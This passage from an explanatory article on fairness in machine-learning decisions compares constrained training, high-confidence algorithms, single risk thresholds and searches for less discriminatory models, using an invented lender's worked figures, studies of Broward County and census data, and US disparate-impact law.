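Agarwal and colleagues build the limit into training. They treat the problem as a game between a learner, which picks a model, and a second player, which sets a price on violations:

1. The learner trains a model in the usual way, with all the prices equal.
2. The second player measures the gaps in the training data and raises the price of any limit that the model breaks.
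3. The learner trains again, with the prices included in the cost of each decision. Approving someone from the group with too few approvals now costs less, and approving someone from the other group costs more.
4. They repeat this until neither could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

For each applicant, the resulting system picks one of the models from all the rounds at random and follows its decision.

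The third step only requires software that can give some training examples more weight than others, so the method works with many kinds of model. Training requires data on people's groups, but scoring new applicants does not. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the final lottery has close to the lowest error that the limits allow. It can break the limits slightly on new applicants, by an amount that shrinks as the number of training examples from each group grows, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

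*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two possible results, which might let a lender limit gaps in interest rates as well as in approvals.

### The price of a limit

With only one limit, a lender can work out by hand what the limit costs. Suppose the invented lender also offers a smaller loan, which earns $200 if repaid and loses $300 if the borrower defaults. Without a limit, the lender approves everyone who scores above 60%, its break-even point. It has 1,000 applicants in each group and a model that gives many different scores. It approves 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67, which it must now raise to 0.8.

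Because the groups are the same size, the limit means that the number of approvals in B, *N*<sub>B</sub>, must be at least 0.8 × *N*<sub>A</sub>. The lender gives this requirement a price, the multiplier λ, and maximizes

profit + λ(*N*<sub>B</sub> − 0.8*N*<sub>A</sub>)

Approving an applicant with score *s* earns 2*s* − 3(1 − *s*), or 5*s* − 3, on average. In group B the approval also earns a credit of λ, and in group A it incurs a charge of 0.8λ. The lender approves anyone for whom the total is positive, so the thresholds are

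group B: *s* > (3 − λ)/5

group A: *s* > (3 + 0.8λ)/5

With λ = 0.25, or $25, the threshold falls to 0.55 in group B and rises to 0.64 in group A.

Whether $25 is the right price depends on how many applicants score near the thresholds. Suppose 50 people in group A score between 60% and 64%, 40 people in group B score between 55% and 60%, and applicants are spread just as evenly over the scores nearby. The lender can then raise the price until it meets the limit, much as in Agarwal and colleagues' game:

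| Price per approval | Thresholds, A and B | Approvals, A and B | Impact ratio | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60%, 60% | 600, 400 | 0.67 | $0 |
| $10 | 61.6%, 58% | 580, 416 | 0.72 | $160 |
| $20 | 63.2%, 56% | 560, 432 | 0.77 | $640 |
| $25 | 64%, 55% | 550, 440 | 0.80 | $1,000 |

Half of the $1,000 is lost profit from loans the lender no longer makes in group A, and half is expected losses on the new loans in group B. If the lender met the limit only by approving more people in group B, or only by refusing more in group A, it would give up $2,000.

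So a hard limit has an implied price whenever it binds, that is, whenever the lender would break it if it could. Here the price is $25, because the lender would earn about that much more if the limit let it fall one approval short in group B. The lender acts as if an extra approval in that group were worth $25, even if nobody there chose the figure or knows about it. On a graph of the lowest achievable loss at each fairness gap, like the one Cen and colleagues use, the price is the slope of the curve at the limit.

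Unlike a penalty, which fixes the price, a constraint fixes the result and lets the price change. Suppose that next year only half as many people in group B score just below 60%. A lender with a limit of 0.8 would still meet it, but the price would rise to about $33. A lender that had kept a penalty of $25 would end up with a ratio of 0.76.

A hard limit stops the lender from trading fairness for profit case by case, but choosing 0.8 over 1.0 as the limit also involves a trade-off with profit. Fully equal selection rates would raise the price to about $49 and the lost profit to about $4,900. A regulator defending the limit should probably know these figures, even if the limit does not depend on them.

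### Demanding high confidence

A model can meet a limit on its training data and break it for new applicants, because the training data are only a sample. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, designed algorithms that take this into account. The user defines a measure *g* that is above zero when the model behaves unacceptably, along with a small probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

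P(*g* ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm should return an unacceptable model for at most one training dataset in twenty. It splits the data in two and uses one part to find a candidate, an accurate model that is predicted to pass a safety test. The test uses the other part to calculate how large the violation could plausibly be. If that figure is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

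The safety test makes a limit stricter than it looks, especially for a small company. Suppose the invented lender tests a candidate model that approves 55% of group A. If the model approves 44% of group B, the ratio in the test data is exactly 0.8, but the model fails because the true ratio could easily be lower. With 1,000 test cases from each group, the lender needs a ratio of about 0.86 in the data to be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8. With 100 cases from each group, it needs about 0.99.

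Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two versions of the new algorithm kept this difference within 0.05 points. In a second experiment, they predicted whether students' grades would average above 3.0 and imposed five fairness criteria in turn. Their algorithms met each limit reliably without losing much accuracy. Fairlearn, the software that grew out of Agarwal and colleagues' method, violated at least one of the limits too often.

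The same researchers show on UMass' *AI Safety* website how a user might set a limit by typing a formula, such as one requiring that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1. The user needs to know what she considers unfair, but not how to adjust a model to prevent it.

Applicants can be harmed even when the algorithm returns "no solution found." They still need an answer, so the company usually falls back on whatever it did before. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on these algorithms, does not assume that this baseline meets the limit. It also acknowledges that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" would satisfy the definition, so a designer has to favor algorithms that return it less often.

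### When no useful model meets the limits

A designer who imposes incompatible limits despite the impossibility theorems may get a model that passes every test but is worthless. Suppose the lender in the first city requires exactly equal selection rates and exactly equal error rates. Its decisions can then do no better than chance. The most profitable rule left is to approve all 2,000 applicants, which earns $200,000 instead of $600,000. In the second city, where fewer people repay, approving everyone would lose money in both groups, so the best rule is to refuse everyone.

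If the first lender adds a predictive parity constraint, it cannot approve everyone either, because 80% of group A would repay but only 60% of group B would. Refusing everyone would still technically satisfy the constraints, but if the lender also has to make at least one loan, no model is feasible. Allowing a tolerance can make useful models feasible again, but according to the work on near-equality, often only if predictions also improve.

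The methods differ in how clearly they reveal such a conflict. Hardt and colleagues' method can return a constant decision, which trivially satisfies equal error rates. Agarwal and colleagues cap the multipliers that penalize violations, so their algorithm can return a model even when the limits contradict each other, but they warn that the guarantees then "become vacuous". Ramirez and colleagues suggest watching the multiplier during training, since one that never stops growing often means that the model cannot meet its limit. Thomas and colleagues' algorithms are the most explicit because they return "no solution found", but this could also mean that there was too little data, and the user has to work out which.

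### Constraints compared with penalties

A lender can't always replace a fairness constraint with a penalty, even if every binding limit has a corresponding penalty weight. The right weight is hard to find, and sometimes no weight works. With the lender's crude two-score model, a penalty either left the ratio at 0.5 or closed the gap completely, so no penalty reliably produces a ratio of 0.8, though a constraint does. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a similar jump can occur in the kind of optimization that neural networks require.

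They also tested how hard it is to tune a penalty, using a task in which a model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. This requirement has much the same form as a limit on a selection rate, though the task was not a fairness test. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the weight adjust itself during training, as in the lender's table, and tried the same 20 values for the speed of adjustment. Fifteen of them hit the target. The resulting model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest model that met the requirement through a fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt means training the model again. Letting the weight adjust itself made a single run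 about 5% longer.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that an employer can understand a fairness limit more easily than a penalty weight, because the limit is in the same units as the predictions. In their simulated hiring problem, an employer wanted its average prediction errors for two groups to differ by no more than 0.1. The penalty weight that achieved this was about 4.9, which nobody could have guessed from the goal. The researchers found it by generating 1,000 sets of applicants for each weight they tried, whereas a real employer has only one set.

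### How the methods perform against each other

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with group thresholds and two older methods on records of income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data. Their method generally matched or outperformed the others, and group thresholds sometimes produced more errors at a similar level of disparity.

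Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two flaws in many comparisons of this kind. Researchers often required group thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while allowing newer methods some tolerance. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one could look good just because its scores were more accurate. To correct for both flaws, Cruz and Hardt took each model with a built-in limit and chose the thresholds that made it as accurate as possible with no fairness limit, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They could then compare methods at the same tolerance.

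They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from the US census. In each case they took the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and gave it group thresholds. At every tolerance, the result matched or beat every other method they tested. Training with Agarwal and colleagues' method also took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

This result is strong for a simple method, but narrow. Cruz and Hardt tested only equal error rates, and only on data in tables, not text or images. Their method also requires each applicant's group membership at decision time, and US employment law forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. An employer might therefore prefer a method that uses group membership only in training, even if it is slower and no more accurate.

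More recent work has turned to neural networks. Group thresholds can still be used with them, but researchers also want limits that work during training. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, report that no existing algorithm comes with a guarantee for this setting in general. They tested four algorithms by training a small network on census records from Oklahoma to predict who earned more than $50,000. They limited the difference between the network's average loss for white people and its average loss for everyone else.

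The algorithm that offered the best compromise raised the error rate on new data from 20.9% to 22.3%, but it reduced the measure of unequal error rates from 0.155 to 0.108 and the measure of unequal selection rates from 0.098 to 0.083. Another algorithm met the limit most closely, but both measures were slightly worse than with no limit. Average loss is convenient to constrain because it changes smoothly during training, but limiting it guarantees little about the approvals and refusals that applicants experience.

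Kliachkin and colleagues also compared constraints with a penalty, using data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Without either, the network exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, although the network trained with it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on new data. The penalty was harder to use. Its results depended heavily on its weight, and the researchers had to run extra experiments to find a good one, whereas they could set a constraint's limit directly.

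## The case for accurate prediction and one threshold for everyone

A hard fairness constraint makes a lender depart from the decisions its best predictions support. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that this is usually a mistake. They recommend that the lender estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can, choose one acceptable level of risk, and apply it to everyone. Two people equally likely to repay then get the same decision, whatever their group.

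### Where the threshold comes from

If an applicant has a probability *p* of repaying, the invented lender's expected profit on its smaller loan is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3, in hundreds of dollars. The lender approves the loan when this is at least zero, which requires *p* to be at least 0.6. The applicant's group doesn't appear in the calculation, because a default costs the lender $300 whoever the borrower is.

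Any other rule earns the lender less. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the lender used thresholds of 64% for group A and 55% for group B. It therefore refused people in A with a score of 62%, who would have earned it $10 each on average, and approved people in B with a score of 56%, who lost it $20 each on average. Lending to one of those people in A instead of one in B would gain the lender an average of $30 without changing the number of loans.

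Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the general result for scores that vary smoothly. The best rule is a single threshold for everyone, unless the rule must equalize selection rates or false positive rates across groups, in which case the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group. So a company that wants either kind of equality while giving up as little as possible has to hold people in different groups to different standards.

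A borrower gains from a loan she can repay, but a default brings her fees and a damaged credit record. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if these benefits and harms are about the same for everyone and stay mostly within each community, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each group separately. They acknowledge that a bank's most profitable threshold may be different. The argument is more convincing for medical tests, where the patient receives both the benefit and the inconvenience, than for loans, where the lender sets the threshold in its own interest.

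A single threshold treats people alike only if the scores are accurate, and accuracy sometimes requires information about the applicant's group. The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS scores, which ignore sex. About 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with about 65% of men, so a court that detained everyone with a 7 would detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men. The same problem arises with a diabetes model that uses age and body mass index but leaves out race. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they in effect use a threshold of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

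Information about group membership doesn't always improve predictions. When Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues added race to their model of violent reoffending, its predictions got no better. But where the information does help, holders of this view would generally like to use it. That puts them at odds with people who think a fair model must ignore group membership, and possibly with the law.

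### Why one threshold produces different error rates

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for the smaller loan at a new branch. In each group, 50 people have a score of 70% and 50 have a score of 50%. The lender approves the people who score 70% and refuses the rest, so the groups have the same error rates.

Then 100 more people from each group apply. Those from group A all have secure jobs and scores of 90%, while those from group B all have heavy debts and scores of 10%. The lender keeps its threshold at 60%, so it approves all the newcomers in A and refuses all those in B. It doesn't change its decision on anyone who applied earlier.

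| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both groups before** | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| **Group A after** | 75% | 83% | 50% |
| **Group B after** | 25% | 50% | 12% |

Creditworthy people in group B now seem to have a much lower chance of approval than those in group A, though the lender still treats applicants with the same score identically. To raise B's false positive rate to 50% by lending more, the lender would have to approve everyone in B with a score of 50% and 28 with a score of 10%.

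Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*. A decision-maker's standard shows in how it treats people at the margin, whose scores are close to the threshold. Error rates also average in people far from the margin, so they depend on a group's whole distribution of risk. A gap in error rates could mean that the decision-maker holds one group to a stricter standard, or just that the groups have different distributions of risk.

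False positive rates can differ between groups even without a history of injustice. Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates on philosophical grounds. In *Fairness in machine learning*, he imagines a caving trip that excludes anyone likely to be over six feet tall, judging by the length of their stride. A long stride is equally good evidence of height in men and women. In his example, the organizers exclude 50% of the men who would have fitted and 20% of the women who would have fitted, because more men are tall.

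Even when two groups have the same average risk, a single threshold will usually give them different selection and error rates if one group has more people at the extremes. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the best threshold does not equalize selection rates or false positive rates. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but a slight change in one of the distributions would break the equality. The theorem concerns exact equality, so the gaps could still be small enough to fall within a tolerance.

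Hardt and colleagues hoped that equal error rates would push companies to collect better data about people whose outcomes they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that, because of inframarginality, a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of bad predictions. They found that a model gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When they deliberately made the Black defendants' scores less accurate, the false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate only when the scores ranked the reoffender higher just 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

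This is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as a sign of equally good information. It is a weaker answer to the point about incentives, because a lender that has to meet a limit still makes more money with better predictions and would lose profit by blurring its own scores.

### What the limits cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated what is lost by requiring equality, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, the Florida county in the COMPAS dispute. They trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then compared four ways of detaining 30% of the defendants before trial: a single threshold for everyone, and the best rule under each of three fairness limits. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data.

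| Limit | Detainees whom a single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column compares crime by released defendants with what it would be under a single threshold. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a lower-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one.

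But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues call these disparities stark and say it is unclear which choice is best in any given situation.

The estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They come from one county more than a decade ago and a model with only a few inputs, such as age, sex, past convictions and the COMPAS score. They also measure the loss from requiring exact equality, and the first reductions in a gap between groups usually cause much smaller losses than the last, as they did for the invented lender.

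There are also ways to reduce the harm without separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues suggest collecting more data to lower everyone's error rates, detaining fewer people from every group, or making mistakes less harmful, for example by supervising defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Lenders have similar options. An applicant with a 62% chance of repaying falls below the invented lender's 65% threshold for the larger loan, but she can get the smaller one.

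### Putting concern for groups into the objective

Someone can accept all this and still want more people in group B to get loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for that by separating the statistical job of estimating risk from the policy job of deciding what to do about it. In their view, a policymaker might reasonably set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, or use a higher threshold for detaining single parents because their children would suffer. But she should not alter the risk estimates to get the result she wants.

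Imagine a public planner who cares about the lender's profit but also thinks that each loan in group B brings society an extra $25 of benefit. She adds the benefit to the calculation for that group:

group A: 5*p* − 3 ≥ 0, so *p* ≥ 0.60

group B: 5*p* − 3 + 0.25 ≥ 0, so *p* ≥ 0.55

She uses the same scores as a planner who cares only about profit. She approves the same 600 people in group A but 440 people in group B instead of 400. The 40 extra loans lose $500 in total, but she values them at $1,000. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.73.

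The hard limit of 0.8 also implied a price of $25, but it made the lender turn away 50 profitable customers in group A, because refusing them raises the ratio. The planner has no reason to refuse them, since she wants more loans in group B and refusing someone in group A doesn't produce any. If she valued each loan in B at $50, her threshold for B would be 50%, and she would reach a ratio of 0.8 without refusing anyone in A whom the lender would otherwise have approved.

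The choice gets harder when the number of places is fixed, because each extra person from one group displaces someone from the other. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Its admissions committee wants both academically prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagree about how to weigh the two. They can still agree to reject any policy that another policy beats on both counts. The remaining policies set one threshold per group and rank the applicants within each group by the same academic score.

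The researchers then required the college to satisfy each of five causal definitions of fairness, which compare what happened to an applicant with what would have happened if her race or the college's decision had been different. For each definition, some unconstrained policy would have admitted a better prepared class and more students from the disadvantaged group than the constrained policy. Two of the definitions allowed only a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

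They prove a similar result for ordinary equal error rates, but not for equal selection rates. A college with two groups sets two thresholds, which is enough to fill its places exactly and equalize selection rates. Equal error rates impose two conditions, so together with filling its places the college has three conditions to meet with two thresholds, which it can do only by coincidence. The criticism is therefore much stronger against equal error rates than against a limit on selection rates like the four-fifths figure. A committee that cared enough about the disadvantaged group might choose a policy that met such a limit anyway.

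This approach requires someone to decide how much an extra loan in group B is worth, and a lender that cares only about profit would place no extra value on it. A government could change that by paying the lender $25 for each loan in group B. The lender would then choose the planner's thresholds on its own and would still want the most accurate predictions it could get. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues would set the amount the way democracies settle other policy questions, and they point to surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing goals in distributing government benefits. Advocates of hard limits might reply that people can agree on 0.8 more easily than on $25, and that an official can quietly lower a subsidy. Separate thresholds may be illegal whether they result from a subsidy or a hard limit.

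### Calibrated scores that hide discrimination

A lender can use calibrated scores and a single threshold and still discriminate on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who mostly live in ZIP codes with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by ZIP code alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each ZIP code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for both groups, and the bank can refuse nearly all its Black applicants without mentioning race. This resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of refusing to lend in certain neighborhoods.

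Suppose 100 people from one neighborhood apply for the smaller loan. Their full records would show that 50 of them have an 80% chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 20% chance. A lender that looks only at the neighborhood gives everyone a score of 50%. The score is calibrated, since half of them would repay, but it is below the 60% threshold, so the lender rejects all 100, including the 50 who have an 80% chance of repaying.

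A decision-maker can also favor a group by ignoring information about its members. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with at least a 30% risk. If the court assigns every white defendant the white average of 20%, it will release them all, including those whose own risk is 30% or more. Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether the court ignored information or never had it.

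The reply is that the appeal of a single threshold rests on the scores being the best available estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel call calibration largely incidental to that appeal. The redlining bank does not use the best available estimates. In the example above, the 50 good customers would each have earned it $100 on average, so it gives up $5,000. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, meaning that the bank acts as if it were willing to pay to avoid certain customers. The economist Gary Becker's original definition also covers a bank that is merely ignorant of its customers' true worth.

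On this view, catching such a bank means inspecting the model and the data behind it as well as the decisions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found no evidence that organizations had deliberately built weak scores, but they used a standard statistical method to predict reoffending in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS did.

This answers the objection in principle, but it is hard for an outsider to use, because they would need the company's data to show that it could have made better predictions. It also works better for information that a lender has and ignores than for information that it never collected. If a group is small and data about its members are expensive, not collecting the data may be the most profitable choice, and then the lender no longer loses the profit that is supposed to discourage discrimination.

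### Biased records of the outcome

Accurate prediction is useful only to the extent that the model predicts the outcome that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will exaggerate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem *label bias* and say it is perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

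Bias in the inputs is easier to handle than bias in the outcome. If past drug arrests predict a Black defendant's behavior less well than a white defendant's, a model that includes race as an input can learn to give those arrests less weight for Black defendants. It can learn this only by comparing its predictions with a reliably measured outcome, so this doesn't work when the outcome is also biased.

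Holders of this view propose instead to predict outcomes that have more reliable records. Drug arrests in the United States are biased against Black and Hispanic people, but for violent crime, the racial mix of the people arrested is close to the mix in victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. Lending records seem more reliable still. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote that a recorded default corresponds "exactly" to the event a lender cares about. The 2023 version says only that it corresponds "more closely" than in other cases. The weaker claim seems right, since whether a struggling borrower defaults can depend on the interest rate and on how patient the lender is.

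The reply is weakest in hiring, where the outcome is often a manager's opinion. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants to the call centre in each group would do good work, but managers would give good ratings to only 50 of every 100 in group B. The most accurate model of the ratings will then underrate group B. Equal error rates would not fix this, because the employer would calculate them from the same ratings and count 20 good workers in group B as bad. Equal selection rates do not use the ratings, so the bias cannot distort them. But they would require the employer to select the same share of each group even if the managers were right and only 50 of every 100 in group B would do good work. The employer cannot determine from the ratings alone whether the managers are right.

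## The case for auditing outcomes and searching for less discriminatory models

A hard constraint and a single threshold both define a fair decision in advance. Under disparate-impact law, a company can build its model however it likes, and must justify it and address whether less discriminatory alternatives exist only if results differ widely between groups. Supporters of this approach want the law to target harm that a company could have avoided by using another available model.

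The impossibility theorems matter less on this view because nobody has to reach equality. In the invented lender's second city, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. The lender's model approves 600 people in A and 400 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. It makes 800 good loans that earn $700 each and 200 bad ones that lose $1,300 each, for a profit of $300,000. Suppose another model approves 550 people in A, 450 of whom repay, and 450 in B, 350 of whom repay. It makes the same number of good and bad loans and the same profit, but its impact ratio is 0.82. The second model fails every exact test of equality, so the theorems don't rule it out, and a court could still ask why the lender didn't use it.

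Someone still has to choose which fairness criterion to use when comparing models. The lender's current model has equal true positive rates and predictive parity, and the alternative gives up both to bring selection rates closer together. Disparate-impact law compares selection rates, but a lender that cares more about another criterion may not see the alternative as fairer.

Some lenders use other fairness criteria to justify a gap between groups. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination. A lawyer at one institution said it compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates. The institution considers the legal risk low if the model doesn't make the historical differences worse, which comes close to using calibration as a defense.

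### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate but less discriminatory one almost always exists. The argument rests on *model multiplicity*, which means that many models can predict the same outcome equally well. If a model is right about nine applicants out of ten, there are ten people it could be wrong about. With thousands of applicants, there are vastly more ways to distribute the same share of mistakes, and some hurt the disadvantaged group less.

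Developers can't avoid creating this variety, because they must choose which inputs to include, how to fill in missing data and how complex the model can be, and training often involves randomness. They usually try many combinations and keep the most accurate model. Black and colleagues suggest also recording the gap in selection rates for each model, which adds little work.

A model with few mistakes leaves less to redistribute. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where the room runs out. They measure a company's success as TPR − λ × FPR, where λ reflects how much a bad approval costs compared with the value of a good one. If group A has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates can match the current model whenever that model scores no higher than

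1 − min(*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>+</sub>, λ*n*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>−</sub>) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the base rates.

To apply the formula to the invented lender, suppose the lender knew exactly who would repay. It would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B and earn $700,000. The cheapest way to equalize selection rates would be to refuse 200 of the people in A who would repay, which would reduce its profit to $560,000. Approving 200 people in B who would default would cost more. So a lender that earns $560,000 or less from these applicants can't say that the arithmetic makes a gap in selection rates unavoidable, and this one earns $300,000.

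But nobody knows exactly who will repay. Laufer and colleagues caution that many of the combinations that are possible on paper may be unattainable by any reasonable model. Their result refutes the claim that base rates alone make every alternative worse, but it doesn't provide an alternative.

### Who has to look

At the third step of a Title VII case, the statute requires the complainant to show an alternative. Black and colleagues would require the company to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search for one before it used the model. They argue that a model can hardly be "necessary" if the company could easily have found an equally good one with less effect on a protected group. The company would do the work, as it would under a built-in limit, and it is better equipped to do so than a plaintiff.

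They find some support for the proposed duty in legal history. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that a business had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. The Supreme Court described the separate third step in 1975. When Congress wrote the test into law in 1991, it defined alternatives according to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that had made plaintiffs' task harder, but the law on that date was unclear. The 1978 federal guidelines expect employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test, and some courts still treat alternatives as part of the employer's burden. This history makes the proposed duty plausible, but courts have not generally adopted it.

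To meet the duty, a company would need a way to collect or estimate data on applicants' groups, test for gaps between groups before and after launch, search for alternative models, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would expect it to spend more when the gap is larger, and to make any investment that pays for itself, such as buying data that improve predictions and reduce the gap. It could not use money already spent on the old model as an excuse.

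The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in its fair lending report for 2023 that lenders must have a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from Regulation B, though Black, Bogen and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the credit statute itself as covering it.

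### How a lender runs a search

The interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues suggest that a typical search goes roughly like this:

1. The modelers build the most accurate model they can, which becomes the baseline. The lender often doesn't record race, so a compliance team estimates it, commonly from surnames and addresses, and calculates the impact ratio.
2. If the gap is large enough to matter, the lender trains other versions. Most firms remove one input at a time and retrain, which they call *drop-one analysis*. A few build thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings.
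3. Staff compare the candidates' performance and impact ratios.
4. The lender keeps the model with the smallest gap among those that perform well enough, or decides to keep the baseline.

Suppose the hypothetical lender tests three alternative models on 2,000 people whose outcomes it knows. It trained one of the models by giving extra weight to creditworthy people in group B.

| Model | Approvals, A and B | Accuracy | Profit | Impact ratio |
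|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600, 400 | 80% | $300,000 | 0.67 |
| One input removed | 590, 410 | 79.5% | $290,000 | 0.69 |
| Different settings | 550, 450 | 80% | $300,000 | 0.82 |
| Reweighted training data | 520, 480 | 78.5% | $270,000 | 0.92 |

The model with different settings is an easy choice over the baseline. The case for going further and using the reweighted model depends on how much performance the lender would have to give up.

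A lender that relied on drop-one analysis would have stopped at 0.69. Several interviewees thought the method no longer worked for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. Many firms avoid newer methods because they fear that using data on race to build a model is disparate treatment, a question the law has not settled.

Trying candidates one by one can find a less discriminatory model but can't prove that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can do both for linear models, which score applicants using a weighted sum of inputs. The lender sets limits on the false positive and false negative rates to protect its business. The software searches all linear models within these limits and either returns one with a smaller gap or certifies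 that there isn't one. A certificate would be valuable to a lender in court, but it covers only that type of model and that dataset, so a different type of model or a new input might still do better.

### What counts as an alternative in court

A model that looks better on paper may be of no use to a plaintiff. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court would have to judge performance on two different sets of people. It would have to measure accuracy on old loans, because new ones may take years to repay and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It can measure selection rates on the people who have applied since the model went into use.

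A plaintiff could exploit this with a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, refuses everyone in the old data who defaulted, and approves everyone in the new data. On the available evidence, the rule is perfectly accurate and has no gap between groups, but it would bankrupt the lender.

No court would accept that rule, but Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between it and an ordinary complex model that has memorized its training data. Developers usually guard against memorization by testing a model on *held-out data*, which is kept out of training. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have seen all the data, leaving none to hold out. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its projected performance. It must be reasonably likely to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap. For two models of the same type,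 a court can project performance by measuring both on the same data. If the lender used a simple model and the plaintiff offers a huge neural network, no formula can settle whether the network's advantage would last, so someone has to judge.

The court must also decide which data to use. A lender might choose arbitrarily between two models that looked the same in development, and a year later the one it rejected might turn out to have had the smaller gap. It seems unfair to use figures the lender couldn't have had to decide whether it did something wrong, but ignoring them makes little sense if the purpose is to treat the next applicants better. Laufer and colleagues leave that conflict for courts to resolve.

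Their experiments suggest that after a company has searched in good faith, a less discriminatory model will often turn up later. They retrained standard models on random samples of the data or with different random starting points, drew 100 models at a time, kept the one with the smallest gap on a set of evaluation data, and tested it on new data. On census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000, its gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of the 100 models. The company's success measure also rose slightly for random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression, a standard linear method. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search made no reliable difference.

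Even in the successful random forest searches, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searched in good faith would usually have rejected a model that later looked better. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected alternative could be evidence that a company knew about a better model and refused to use it. That inference is reasonable if the alternative looked better at the time, but a court that relies on later data could punish companies for searching.

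### How hard the search is

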